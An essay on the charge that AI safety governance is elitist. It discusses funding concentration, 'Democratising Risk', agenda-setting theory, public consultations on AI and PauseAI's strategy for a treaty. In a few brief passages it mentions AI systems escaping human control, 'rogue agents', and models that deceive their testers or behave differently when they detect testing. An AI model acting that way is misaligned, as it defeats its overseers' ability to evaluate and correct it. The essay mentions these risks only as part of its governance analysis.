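# Persuasion campaigns and deliberative participation as answers to the charge that AI governance is elitist

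## The charge that AI governance is run by an elite

AI governance is the set of laws, company policies, technical standards and international agreements that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns familiar matters such as privacy and discrimination. A smaller and newer part concerns catastrophic risk, the risk that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death, loss of human control or extinction. The elitism critique is the complaint that a small, unrepresentative group sets the aims of this newer part without the consent or input of the people affected. Critics have made this complaint since at least 2021, and several of them work on catastrophic risk themselves.

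Research on catastrophic risk from AI is usually called AI safety. Most of it happens inside AI companies or at non-profits that have more money than universities and move faster, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. US science agencies have shown little interest in the subject, so the non-profits depend on donations, mostly from people close to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to work out where money does the most good. Staff move easily between these organisations. METR, a non-profit that tests the most advanced models, grew out of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder Paul Christiano had worked at OpenAI and later headed safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a study in the journal First Monday, describes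 the field as one community with its own web forums, career advice, forecasts and prize competitions, whose members are spread across technology companies, universities and policy organisations.

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, dominates AI safety funding. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a table on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts Coefficient's AI safety grants at $400 million in 2025, against $60 million from Longview Philanthropy. An essay on the same forum, *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, estimates that Coefficient almost always gives at least ten times as much as anyone else in AI safety. That looks a little high, since Coefficient gave less than seven times as much as Longview in 2025, and the table expects it to give about three times as much in 2026 ($1 billion against $350 million). Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) attributes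 the new name to a shift towards serving many donors. But adding donors doesn't add decision-makers if they all give through the same staff of about 70.

Governments pay for more of the work than they used to. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, public money overtook philanthropy around 2023, when half a dozen public bodies, including Britain's AI Security Institute, turned a field with one donor into an international one. The next large private sums will probably come from the industry itself. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reported that Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the price of the company's November 2026 stock market listing. Charities for global health and animal welfare also hope for a share, so nobody knows how much will reach AI safety. But the field does rely on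 the industry's money. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that Redwood Research, which investigated rogue agents at OpenAI, runs on a $36 million grant, and that the next wave of such money depends on the AI companies' own listings.

### Four complaints under one word

People who call this arrangement elitist may mean any of four things:

- The people in the field are unrepresentative. They come from a few cities, a few universities and a narrow band of society.
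- Their assumptions are narrow. They share moral and technical beliefs that most people do not hold, or have never considered.
- The people who would bear the risks of AI, and the costs of measures against those risks, have not consented to either.
- A few people choose which problems count, and so where research money and official attention go.

An institution can answer one of these four complaints without answering the others. A foundation could hire a staff that matched the world's population on every trait and still award grants without consulting anybody. A large majority of voters could approve a policy, and so consent to it, even though three people had chosen the options on the ballot. A field could take in philosophers of every school and still include only philosophers. Most writing on the subject treats the four complaints as one, which makes it easy to answer only the least demanding,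 usually by recruiting more widely.

### "Democratising Risk"

The fullest early statement of the charge came from two insiders. Carla Zoe Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Luke Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) challenged the whole study of existential risk, which covers AI along with engineered pandemics, nuclear war and climate change.

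Cremer and Kemp criticize a cluster of three ideas they call the techno-utopian approach. Transhumanism is the view that there is value in humans turning into, or making way for, longer-lived and more capable beings. Total utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall, counting everyone who might ever live. Strong longtermism is the view that in some situations the effects on the far future should settle what people do now. Together these ideas shaped the field's original definition of existential catastrophe, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom included a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity." By that definition, a nuclear war that kills everyone and a billion years of fair, sustainable life without major new technology are both existential catastrophes. Cremer and Kemp suspect that few people would agree.

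The argument against letting this group lead is that a list of existential risks contains a moral view, because which dangers count depends on which future one wants, and that this moral view is rare. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of moral theories that includes utilitarianism. A 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association found that 90% of its respondents were men, with a median age in the early thirties. Every protective measure also has drawbacks for someone. Bostrom has discussed real-time surveillance of the whole world as a defence against technologies that could wreck civilisation. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* recommends research into safe advanced AI but does not recommend delaying or stopping it. Whether either approach is worthwhile depends on what one values, and Cremer and Kemp do not think a tiny minority should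 decide that for humanity.

Cremer and Kemp borrow their definition of "elite" from the political theorist Hélène Landemore: a group that has decision-making power and that a random draw from the population would be unlikely to produce. An unrepresentative group without such power, such as a chess club, is not an elite. To answer the obvious objection that scholars of existential risk merely write papers, Cremer and Kemp give examples of the field's influence: a UN Secretary-General's report that took up its ideas, a British prime minister who cited Ord, and a think tank that carried its advice into the UK government. They also count $196 million that Open Philanthropy had given for work on AI risk by December 2021, about half of what it gave in 2025 alone.

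The weakest step in the case is from "few philosophers are utilitarians" to "few people share the field's priorities". Cremer and Kemp concede that there is little survey evidence on what the wider public wants from the far future, and they accept that most people would want to avoid extinction. Their argument is therefore strongest when a policy trades one good against another, such as safety against liberty or growth, and much weaker against someone who is only trying to keep people alive by ordinary means.

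Cremer and Kemp give three reasons for favouring democracy over simply finding better experts. First, the future of humanity is a common project, so anyone who wants to exclude some views must justify doing so. Second, in formal models, diverse groups can solve hard problems more accurately than uniform groups of individually better solvers, a result Landemore extended to democracies. Third, voters restrain dangerous decisions because they rarely tolerate a catastrophe that would fall on themselves. Cremer and Kemp cite evidence that democracies prevent famines and go to war less often.

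As remedies, they propose that scholars separate the study of how catastrophes happen from the ethics of which futures are worth having, state their assumptions openly, and learn from risk assessment in climate science and disaster research. They also propose that the field recruit people with different values and beliefs. Proposals to reduce risk, in their view, should go through deliberative assemblies and go ahead only after a wider pool of ordinary citizens approves them.

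That last remedy deals directly with consent. It does less to change who chooses the problems, since citizens would be judging recommendations that scholars had already written. Cremer and Kemp also mention assemblies where people from around the world would discuss the futures they prefer, which would give citizens more say in that choice, but they discuss the idea only briefly.

The paper's reception provided further evidence on the charge. In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer (2021) reported that senior scholars had tried to prevent the paper's publication, largely for fear of offending funders, though she did not know whether the fear was warranted. She called for breaking up the big funding bodies and giving people lower down some control over grants. Several grantmakers replied that the fear was unwarranted. One wrote that whoever had issued the warnings did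 not speak for Open Philanthropy, and others offered money for further criticism. There is no reason to doubt them, but when one donor matters this much to a field, people may stay silent without being told to. Other readers attacked the paper's argument. One complained that it asserted more than it argued and ignored the difficulty of bringing future generations into a democratic process. That is a serious gap in a paper about human extinction, because people not yet born cannot vote or sit in an assembly.

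### The quarrel with AI ethics

A second version of the charge came from other experts, researchers in AI ethics who study harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and the mistreatment of workers. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risk, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. The letter cited *Stochastic Parrots*, a well-known paper on the dangers of language models, and the researchers who wrote it objected. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, told Reuters that the letter asserted priorities that benefited the institute's supporters, and that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, attributes the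 harm to the acts of people and corporations, and asks regulators to work on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour.

*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (Thorburn et al., 2023) collects the complaints from both the AI ethics and AI safety camps. Critics from AI ethics call the safety camp elitist because it seems to care about harm only when it reaches the majority, while algorithmic harm tends to fall on minorities. Some say the safety camp is interested in extinction because its members are well-off and unlikely to suffer from AI unless everyone else does too. The critics also say that the safety camp is better organised and better placed, and that it draws money, students and regulators away from present problems.

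The AI safety camp disputes that it has more resources. It also thinks that AI ethics dismisses the danger of uncontrollable AI without sound arguments, and that a policy addressing only present harms might therefore do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. Thorburn and colleagues warn that these pictures of the two camps are stereotypes, and they trace much of the quarrel to a factual disagreement about how likely AI systems are to escape human control. If they are right, much of the dispute is not about elitism. People who sincerely expect extinction are hardly ignoring minorities, who would die too. The complaint about who got to choose the priorities holds whatever the odds are, but it applies to both camps. Moving grants from safety researchers to ethics researchers would put different experts in charge, but it would give non-experts no new say unless the ethics researchers consulted them.

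### Keeping the public out on purpose

Neither of these criticisms requires that anybody meant to exclude the public. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in April 2026, makes that stronger claim: the field "excluded the public by design". Its early members, on this account, thought that a small group of very clever people with enough money and computing power could save the world, and needed no permission to try. They put their effort into long blog posts and closed meetings with executives and policymakers, and saw little point in explaining advanced AI to people who were not drafting policy. The people who feel AI's effects most directly today, among them new graduates looking for work, women humiliated by faked sexual images and content moderators in Nairobi, had almost no place in the conversation. (Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, so the criticism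 comes from within the same circle of money.)

As support, the article cites interviews with 17 AI safety experts, who named overly theoretical argument and insularity among the field's biggest mistakes. McLean (2024) conducted the interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* between March 2023 and February 2024, choosing people partly for variety of opinion and partly because they were easy to reach. All of them took existential risk at least somewhat seriously, and nobody was available from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the oldest and most criticised organisation in the field.

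Eight of the 17 called the field too insular, but they meant different things by it. Two wanted better relations with AI ethics, two wanted more contact with universities, two missed the social sciences and two disliked the jargon. Only three said that the field had underrated public support and policy. Holly Elmore, who founded the US branch of the protest group PauseAI, came closest to Transformer's thesis. She suspected that the insularity was deliberate, because members wanted to work only with people who thought as they did. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that outsiders could hardly tell the field's stated motives from a plain wish for power when both led to the same behaviour. The interviews show that insiders were uneasy about a closed circle, but they are much weaker evidence that insiders wanted the public to decide anything.

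The field kept to a closed circle mainly for fear of starting a race. If politicians and investors came to believe that superintelligence was possible and would bring enormous power, they might rush to build it, so quiet work with a few trusted people looked safer. Transformer grants that this fear had some basis, since Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*, written as a warning, helped to inspire the founding of OpenAI. But the readers who acted on the book were rich and technically able, the people the field was already talking to. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, compared the result to a climate movement whose members had founded the three biggest oil companies. Keeping the public at a distance did nothing to prevent that, and the argument for secrecy is much weaker now that the race is in full view.

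Expertise is the more durable defence. A vote cannot settle whether a model can deceive its testers or how fast capabilities will grow. Anton Leicht, a commentator interviewed by Transformer, thinks the field's two main assets are its credibility as experts and a vague public liking for regulation, and he fears that a clumsy popular movement would squander both. He also expects that a movement that takes on everyone's worries would end up dropping existential risk. A commenter on *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made*, which reports McLean's findings, defended the early technical focus on the grounds that the first members had so little talent for politics that they would probably have failed at it and done harm. Working among acquaintances is also fast. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing group Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier are like three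 years elsewhere, and ordinary academic review looks very slow by that standard.

All this supports leaving technical findings to technical people, but not the choice of how much risk is acceptable or what AI should be for. Specialists know the stakes of that choice better than most people but have no better claim to make it. Some insiders have turned to persuading the public anyway, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. They treated it as a distraction for years but now do it wholeheartedly, with a book, a speaking tour and a meeting with Senator Bernie Sanders.

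Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026) distinguishes addressing the public from letting it take part, and examines two widely read forecasts. "AI 2027" (AI Futures Project, April 2025) describes month by month how a race to superintelligence might unfold, with a real chance that humans lose control. "Europe 2031" (June 2026) warns that Europe, with 5% of the world's computing power for AI and one leading lab, must turn its policy around within months or become irrelevant. In Landemore's reading, the first treats the public as a population for elites to protect, and the second treats it, at best, as an audience to mobilise behind a plan that officials in Brussels and company boards have already made. She finds that neither addresses what ordinary people want from the technology. She finds the same gap in "We Must Act Now", a July 2026 statement by more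 than 200 economists and AI researchers, which calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act and mentions society only as the beneficiary.

Landemore designs citizens' assemblies and wants a worldwide public consultation on AI, so she has a stake in the diagnosis. A forecast also records what its writers expect, which may differ from what they want. Landemore herself says that Michiel Bakker, a co-author of "Europe 2031", was the first to raise the idea of a global constitution for AI that most people could accept. Her reading represents the texts more fairly than it does their writers. Her distinction is still useful, because someone can protect or rally the public without learning what it thinks.

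### Two answers from 2023

Both main answers to the charge took shape in 2023. The pause letter appeared in March with more than 1,000 signatures from researchers and technology leaders, and eventually gathered over 30,000. On 30 May, as Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, more than 350 researchers, executives and others signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind were among them. In June Meta announced a Community Forum on generative AI. The same year the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, introduced what it called alignment assemblies and worked with Anthropic to draw principles for a model from about 1,000 Americans. OpenAI chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and paid them to test ways of collecting public input.

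One answer to the charge is a persuasion campaign. Its organisers choose a demand, such as PauseAI's call for a halt to the most powerful systems, and then seek public support for it through protests, petitions and lobbying. This adds many non-experts to what would otherwise be a small group of specialists.

The other answer is deliberative participation, in which members of the public learn about a question, discuss it and form their own recommendations. They may reach conclusions the organisers did not expect or want. But someone else has usually chosen the question, and a company or government decides what to do with the recommendations.

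## What it means to set the agenda

Agenda-setting power is the ability to decide which questions a group takes up and which options it considers. People can have other kinds of influence without it. They can speak at a public hearing, sit on a panel that matches the population in age and sex, or cast an equal vote, even when someone else has decided what the hearing, panel or vote is about.

An example shows how much this power can matter. Suppose a country spends nothing on testing AI models, and a regulator who wants as much money as possible can put a single figure to a yes-or-no vote. The middle voter wants to spend $40 million, with half the other voters wanting to spend more and half wanting to spend less. This voter dislikes overspending as much as underspending by the same amount, and so will accept $79 million, which is slightly closer to $40 million than zero is. The regulator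 therefore asks for $79 million and wins a fair vote for nearly double what the middle voter wanted. If voters could have added a figure of their own, $40 million would have beaten it. Carpenter (2023), in *Agenda Democracy*, traces this idea of agenda-setting, as the power to make a proposal that others vote on, to 1978 work by Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal.

Carpenter defines an agenda more broadly, as the subset of items to which public institutions or public political activity are restricted. The items can be problems, solutions, methods or even vocabulary. Someone who persuades everybody that a carbon tax is politically impossible has removed it from the agenda without a vote. Carpenter doesn't think restricting the agenda is undemocratic in itself, since nobody can discuss everything. He cares about how close the working agenda is to the one people want, and whether they can contest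 and change it.

### Issues that never come up

In 1961 the political scientist Robert Dahl published a study of who had won the important disputes in New Haven, Connecticut. Different groups had won different disputes, so he concluded that no single elite ran the city. The following year, Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that with this method Dahl could only count disputes that had started. In the passage Carpenter quotes, they argue that people also exercise power when they confine public debate to issues that are "comparatively innocuous" to themselves. For example, a landlord who can keep rents off the council's agenda doesn't have to win a vote on them.

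Agenda-setting is hard to study because an issue nobody raised leaves little trace. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) criticises Bachrach and Baratz for failing to distinguish cases where someone covertly keeps an issue down from cases where customs and institutions do so without anyone planning it. It also argues that their approach is of little help to empirical research. That complaint is fair for the study of a whole city but less serious for an organised public process, which usually has a written brief, a list of speakers and some record of what people tried to raise.

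Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, show how to use such records. They read 22 documents on public-sector AI in Oakland, Detroit and Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. They counted a claim as missing from an official document only when a community document, public testimony or a report from the time showed that somebody had made it. In Allegheny, researchers working with affected families had recorded an objection to treating poverty as a sign that parents will mistreat a child. The county's documents on its screening tool mention six project meetings but not this objection. Pandey and Saxena blame the categories in which officials keep records more than anyone's bad faith. Their method can't test that explanation, but it can show that a gap exists, which is enough for judging a process.

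Steven Lukes added in 1974 that powerful people may not need to keep anything off the agenda if they can get others to want what suits the powerful. This is much harder to detect, because agreement among people who have been misled looks the same as agreement among people who haven't. Carpenter's definition excludes this kind of power, since none of his meanings of "agenda" involves changing what well-informed people fundamentally prefer. Lukes's worry applies to both answers to the elitism critique, because campaigns and deliberative meetings both tend to change minds. An observer can't easily tell whether participants came to their new views on their own, but can find out who chose the speakers and the reading.

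### Dahl's fourth criterion

Dahl himself came to treat control of the agenda as a condition of democracy. Dahl (1998), in *On Democracy*, imagines an association whose members are writing a constitution and want to govern themselves as equals. He gives five criteria:

- Effective participation: members have equal opportunities to make their views known to the others before a decision.
- Equality in voting: every vote counts the same.
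- Enlightened understanding: members have equal opportunities to learn about the alternatives and their likely consequences.
- Control of the agenda: only the members decide "how and, if they choose, what matters" go on it.
- Inclusion: all, or nearly all, adult permanent residents have these rights.

To explain why the first three are not enough, Dahl supposes that a few members secretly want the largest property owners to get their way. They propose a constitution with free discussion, equal votes and good information, but members may vote only on matters that an executive committee puts on the agenda, and only the largest property owners may join the committee. The owners could then prevent a vote on anything that threatened them.

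The words "if they choose" make the criterion less demanding, because members may leave the routine work of drafting an agenda to a committee, provided that they can take the job back. Dahl calls this final control. In a public process on AI, organisers can therefore reasonably write the first version of a question, since someone has to, but participants must be able to change it. Dahl accepts that no state has ever fully met his criteria and offers them as a standard for comparison. The idea long predates Dahl. Landauer (2023), in *Demos (a)kurios?*, finds that elite theorists and ordinary citizens in ancient Greece both thought democracy required citizens to have the power to decide and agenda-setting power to be widely shared.

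### Arnstein's ladder

Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation to Model Cities, a US federal programme for poor neighbourhoods, and had seen a lot of participation that changed nothing. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), she used eight rungs to rank the kinds of participation she had seen. She called the bottom two non-participation, the next three tokenism and the top three citizen power.

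| Rung | What happens | Arnstein's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Officials use citizens as proof of support | Residents sign for a new service centre without learning that it will only refer them to the same old agencies |
| 2. Therapy | Officials treat citizens as the problem | A father complains that a hospital sent home his baby, who died that day; an agency board invites him to childcare sessions |
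| 3. Informing | Officials talk and citizens listen | Officials in Providence explain, in technical terms, why a white district should get four playgrounds and a black one two |
| 4. Consultation | Citizens give opinions that officials may ignore | Officials in New Haven ask a hostile meeting to raise hands for or against a health clinic |
| 5. Placation | Citizens advise and officials decide | A few hand-picked poor residents sit on a board that others control |
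| 6. Partnership | Both sides share decisions under rules that neither can change alone | Philadelphia residents win five of eleven seats on a policy committee |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizens hold most seats or a veto | A New Haven neighbourhood corporation writes the city's plan and holds eleven of 21 board seats |
| 8. Citizen control | Citizens run the programme | Farmers in Alabama elect the board of their own marketing cooperative |

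Arnstein argues that people on the middle rungs of her ladder of participation can speak but can't make sure that anyone will heed them. Only about fifteen of the first 75 Model Cities programmes shared much power with residents, and in all but one of those the residents had forced the city to do it. In Philadelphia, the city had written an application of more than 400 pages and then called a hasty meeting to get it endorsed. Residents threatened to protest unless they had time to review it. They then wrote a new section that replaced their weak advisory role with shared power, and the city put it into the application word for word. This was a direct form of agenda-setting power, because it changed the rules for later decisions.

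Arnstein also saw how not knowing the options can distort people's answers. Survey after survey found that poor mothers most wanted playgrounds for small children. But most of the women did not know what else was available and asked for something small in the hope of getting it. Arnstein suspected that they would have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free health insurance was possible.

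Sherry Arnstein called her ladder of citizen participation a simplification, since the real world might have 150 rungs. A bigger problem here is that the ladder puts several kinds of power on one scale. A binding vote on somebody else's question doesn't fit on any rung, because the voters have the last word on a matter they didn't choose. *The urban right to AI* (2026), which adapts the ladder to AI, places user surveys, one-off consultations and transparency reports on its middle, tokenistic rungs. It adds that consultation may not be enough while the organisers control the agenda, the data and the standards of evaluation.

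A newer scale has a similar problem. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, describe six levels at which an AI company or a government could share power:

- Level 0: the authority decides alone.
- Level 1: it asks for public input when it likes, on a subject it chooses.
- Level 2: the public process produces a finished rule, which takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance.
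- Level 3: the result binds the authority.
- Level 4: a binding process starts automatically when some condition arises, such as the launch of a new model.
- Level 5: the public process also governs when and how such processes take place.

Ovadya and colleagues put Meta's Community Forums on AI at level 1. Most of the agenda-setting power comes only at the top of their scale, so a company could reach level 3 and still write every question itself.

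### Five questions for any process

It is easier to compare processes by asking about each kind of power separately:

- **Who picks the question?** This covers the subject and also its wording. "How should we deploy this system?" assumes that someone will deploy it.
- **Who picks the options and the evidence?** Arnstein's playgrounds belong here, and so does Lukes's worry about speakers and reading.
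- **Who can add or strike out items?** This is Dahl's final control. It matters most when the organisers have written the first draft.
- **Who decides?** A process can end in a decision or in advice to somebody else who decides.
- **Who must answer the result?** An answer may mean carrying out the result or giving public reasons for refusing. The important word is "must".

Three hypothetical cases show why it helps to distinguish them. In the first, an AI company holds a binding referendum on whether to release its next model in June or in September, and every adult in the country votes. This gives the public more power than most real processes do, but the company wrote the question and both options, and nobody can add "not at all". How much this matters depends on what voters would have added. They have lost nothing if nearly everyone wanted a release in June, but if most would have refused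 the release, the referendum has the same flaw as the regulator's $79 million.

Suppose three people draft a petition for a halt to the training of larger models, and a million people sign it. The three chose the problem and the remedy, and each signer decided only whether to add a name. The signatures show that many people support the demand, but not that they would have made it their priority. Still, the petition may force a legislature to discuss something it had preferred to ignore. Carpenter counts petitions among the ways people without office can change an agenda, and cites the campaigns that asked British and American legislators to take up slavery when many assumed that legislators could not or should not. So the petition shifts some agenda-setting power away from legislators, but mainly to the three drafters. That power would spread further if the signers could amend the text, or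 if anyone could easily start a rival petition and get the same hearing.

In the last case, a company asks a jury of 24 people, chosen by lottery, how polite its chatbot should be to children. The jurors are free to rewrite the question, and they ask instead whether the company should sell the chatbot to schools at all. They call their own witnesses and vote against selling it. The company has no duty to reply, and does not. The jurors have complete control over their own agenda but none over the company's. Their verdict might embarrass the company, but only if newspapers report it.

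### Three governments ask about AI

Governments have used public calls for written comments, which are older and cheaper than any of these methods. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared three such calls, choosing the United States, Colombia and Australia partly because these governments published the comments, which Canada, for example, does not do. The American call concerned open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Colombia asked about a draft national roadmap for ethical and sustainable AI, and Australia about a discussion paper on responsible AI.

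For each country, Aaronson and Moreno sorted the respondents into groups and asked who took part, how the government had reached out, what background material it had provided, whether it had tried to attract a broad range of people, and whether officials could show they had used the comments. They then placed each government on the International Association for Public Participation (IAP2) scale, which runs from informing the public to letting it make the final decision.

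| | United States | Colombia | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open for comment | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 | 1 June to 4 August 2023 |
| Responses | 326 | 73 | 510, of which 447 are public |
| Largest group | Individuals (74%) | Academics (58%) | Individuals (36%) |
| What officials did next | Published a report that did not show how comments had influenced it | Published a final roadmap six days after comments closed | Published a response that linked concerns to planned measures |

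Roughly one person in a million responded to the American call for comment. Officials announced it in speeches at Washington think tanks and in the government's official journal, and posed nine questions with 52 sub-questions. Most respondents answered only a few. Three-quarters wrote as individuals, but Aaronson and Moreno judge that these were mainly people with a stake in the debate over open and closed models, rather than members of the general public.

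Colombia's ministry finished its draft two days before the call opened but did not attach it to the announcement. One respondent complained that it was hard to find. When Aaronson and Moreno wrote to the ministry, it replied that its technical team had carefully analysed the comments and included relevant contributions. The final roadmap kept the draft's structure and content and did not mark any changes. Officials may have made small improvements in those six days, but readers cannot check.

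Australia did much more. Besides taking written submissions, it held a virtual town hall with 345 participants and eleven roundtables with about 200 in total. Its response in January 2024 cited particular submissions, from an anonymous individual as well as from companies. It also promised a temporary expert group to advise on AI safeguards, which worked until September. Aaronson and Moreno still rate all three governments the same: each informed, consulted and acknowledged the public, and none was responsive. That seems harsh on Australia. An expert advisory group is a modest concession, but by Aaronson and Moreno's own account, the government set it up partly because people had asked for specialised oversight.

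In all three countries, officials chose the subject, wrote the background papers and made the decisions. Respondents could raise anything they liked in a comment, but they could not put it on the agenda. No government appears to have been required to explain what it had done with each main point, though Australia came closest to doing so by choice. Aaronson and Moreno concentrate on how many people took part, how well prepared they were and whether anyone listened, but don't ask whether respondents could change the question. Most of their remedies, such as wider publicity, clearer materials and regular town halls, would likewise give people a better hearing. Even with three million responses, officials would still have chosen the 52 American sub-questions.

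The law can impose a duty to answer, as it does in Oakland. The city council may approve police surveillance technology only after it has considered the recommendation of a citizens' privacy commission and found that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena contrast this with Allegheny, where the county presented its meetings as something it had done for the community. Oakland's council can still overrule the commission, and enforcement has not been automatic. The commission consisted of nine volunteers without full-time staff, and a lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney's office of withholding documents the commission had requested.

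### Questions of fact and questions of value

There is a serious case for keeping non-experts away from the agenda when the subject is technical. People can choose among three sensible options without knowing why specialists ruled out thirty others, but to draw up the list they need to know what could be on it. Few people outside the field would think to ask whether an AI model behaves differently when it can tell that someone is testing it. If the public set the agenda from what it knows now, it might leave out the most dangerous problem and spend the time on familiar ones. The example of the mothers who asked for playgrounds also supports this view. According to this argument, the power to set the agenda is worth little to people who lack the knowledge to use it, and may even harm them.

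The reply begins by dividing technical matters into questions of fact and questions of value. A question of fact, such as how often a safety test misses a dangerous model, has an answer that doesn't depend on what anybody wants, even if nobody knows it yet. A question of value is about what to aim for, or how much of one good thing to give up for another, such as how many missed models would be tolerable in return for new medicines two years sooner. An expert in testing can answer the first question far better than a bus driver can, but has no better claim to settle the second.

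Dahl argues against what he calls guardianship, the old proposal that the wisest should rule because people already trust doctors and pilots with their lives. He replies that a doctor may know best how to diagnose and treat an illness, but the patient still decides whether to have the treatment. Government policy involves choosing ends and trading them off, which requires evidence but can never be settled by evidence alone. He adds that specialists often disagree about means as well, and that rulers with unchecked power tend to abuse it, however wise they were at the start.

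Many real decisions contain both kinds of question. Ovadya and colleagues suggest that a democratic process could suit decisions about safety thresholds, the standards a model must meet before release, because the risks are large enough to justify the effort and fall on outsiders who can't easily opt out. Suppose a rule bans any model with more than a one-in-a-million yearly chance of causing mass deaths. Engineers have to estimate whether a model passes, but they couldn't have determined by experiment that one in a million was the right limit. The two questions overlap when estimates differ a thousandfold, as they easily could here, because choosing which estimate to act on is partly a choice about how cautious to be.

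Whoever sorts the questions into these two groups therefore also has the power to set the agenda. In Allegheny, the official ethical review concentrated on how accurately the screening tool predicted maltreatment, and concluded that not using the most accurate tool would itself raise ethical problems. Pandey and Saxena point out that the review did not address whether poverty should count against a family at all. It treated a question of value as a question of fact, which left the families no way to press their objection. Carpenter accepts that there can be good scientific or ethical reasons to leave a subject to experts, but insists that doing so still restricts the agenda. Participants need to be able to challenge that restriction like any other.

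The objection does show that people should learn about a subject before they set an agenda for it, which Dahl's criterion of enlightened understanding already requires. But experts have gaps in their knowledge too. Arnstein reports that professional planners in Denver assumed that poor residents who paid high prices at local shops needed consumer education. The residents explained that the shopkeepers gave credit and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare cheque. The two sides dropped the education programme and agreed to set up credit institutions. This kind of knowledge is likely to be most useful on questions about how AI affects jobs, schools and public services, but it will help much less in judging whether a model is deceiving its testers.

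## Campaigns that mobilise the public behind a set demand

PauseAI wants governments to halt development of the most advanced general-purpose AI, under a binding international treaty, until somebody knows how to keep such systems under control. Joep Meindertsma founded the group in 2023 as an online chat server, and its leaders have explained in unusual detail how they expect public pressure to change policy. In mid-2026 PauseAI published a long strategy statement that also asked for donations. The group had enough money to last until October, and its leaders told readers that few other donations would do as much good, which is a reason for some caution about their account of their own achievements. The statement covers the international federation but not PauseAI US, a separate organisation that Holly Elmore runs differently.

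### The legislator who agrees and does nothing

The strategy starts from an imaginary meeting in which a policy expert ably briefs a member of the European Parliament on catastrophic risk. The member is more or less convinced, but she goes back to other work. Acting would mean opposing an industry that her own government is courting, and no voter has ever written to her about the subject. A better briefing wouldn't change that. But if her constituents had been writing to her steadily for six months before the meeting, she could act and defend her decision to her colleagues.

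PauseAI's leaders say that the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with them at a conference they held in the European Parliament in February 2026, and asked for more public support. A volunteer in Australia had a similar meeting with a politician's aide, who said that no constituent had ever raised AI. The volunteer found this hard to believe, having seen surveys in which four-fifths of people said they were worried about the technology. But people who worry about AI don't necessarily write to a politician about it.

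These are only anecdotes, and asking for more public support can be a polite way to end a meeting. Governments also sometimes act without that support. One reader of the strategy pointed to the US administration's ban on Fable, an Anthropic model. Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, conceded in reply that it would be too strong to say politicians never act without an organised public. He argues more narrowly that a lasting international pause needs sustained pressure because it would constrain both a powerful industry and governments that want to lead in AI, and because a new president can quickly undo what the last one did. PauseAI also accepts that countries reached a moratorium on human cloning without a strong constituency behind it, but argues that the incentives to continue are much stronger for AI. That seems right, since no country was relying on human cloning for its economy.

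### From concern to a treaty

PauseAI lists five conditions for a pause and says that its own work mainly serves three of them.

| Condition | Who is meant to supply it |
|---|---|
| Public support visible enough that leaders gain by signing | PauseAI |
| Agreement among experts and other senior figures that pausing is the responsible course | Scientists and policy organisations |
| Enough political will in several major powers to make staying out unattractive | PauseAI |
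| A technical and legal framework ready to put into effect | Policy organisations |
| The capacity to turn a sudden event into political action | PauseAI |

Volunteers start by recruiting people they know. The recruits form local groups, whose letters, meetings and marches show politicians that voters care. Politicians who privately agreed now find it safer to say so. Some governments adopt controls, which makes it harder for the rest to refuse. Then an accident or a scandal brings a surge of attention, and a treaty becomes possible for a short time. PauseAI's leaders believe that only a movement built beforehand can use that opportunity.

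PauseAI relies on personal recruitment because of research on earlier movements. In 1986 the sociologist Doug McAdam published a study of Freedom Summer, a dangerous civil rights campaign in Mississippi in 1964. All the applicants already believed in the cause. The main differences between those who went and those who withdrew were whether they knew other participants and whether they had organised before. PauseAI therefore trains organisers to train others, and puts less effort into reaching strangers through the media.

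The condition about major powers looks like the hardest to meet. Companies in the United States and China build the most advanced AI, and the federation has no organised presence in either country. Its members hope that other governments will press the United States and China to negotiate. A founding director of PauseAI Australia put the chance of a treaty at about 15% when he started. He has since raised his estimate, but it is still well below 50%.

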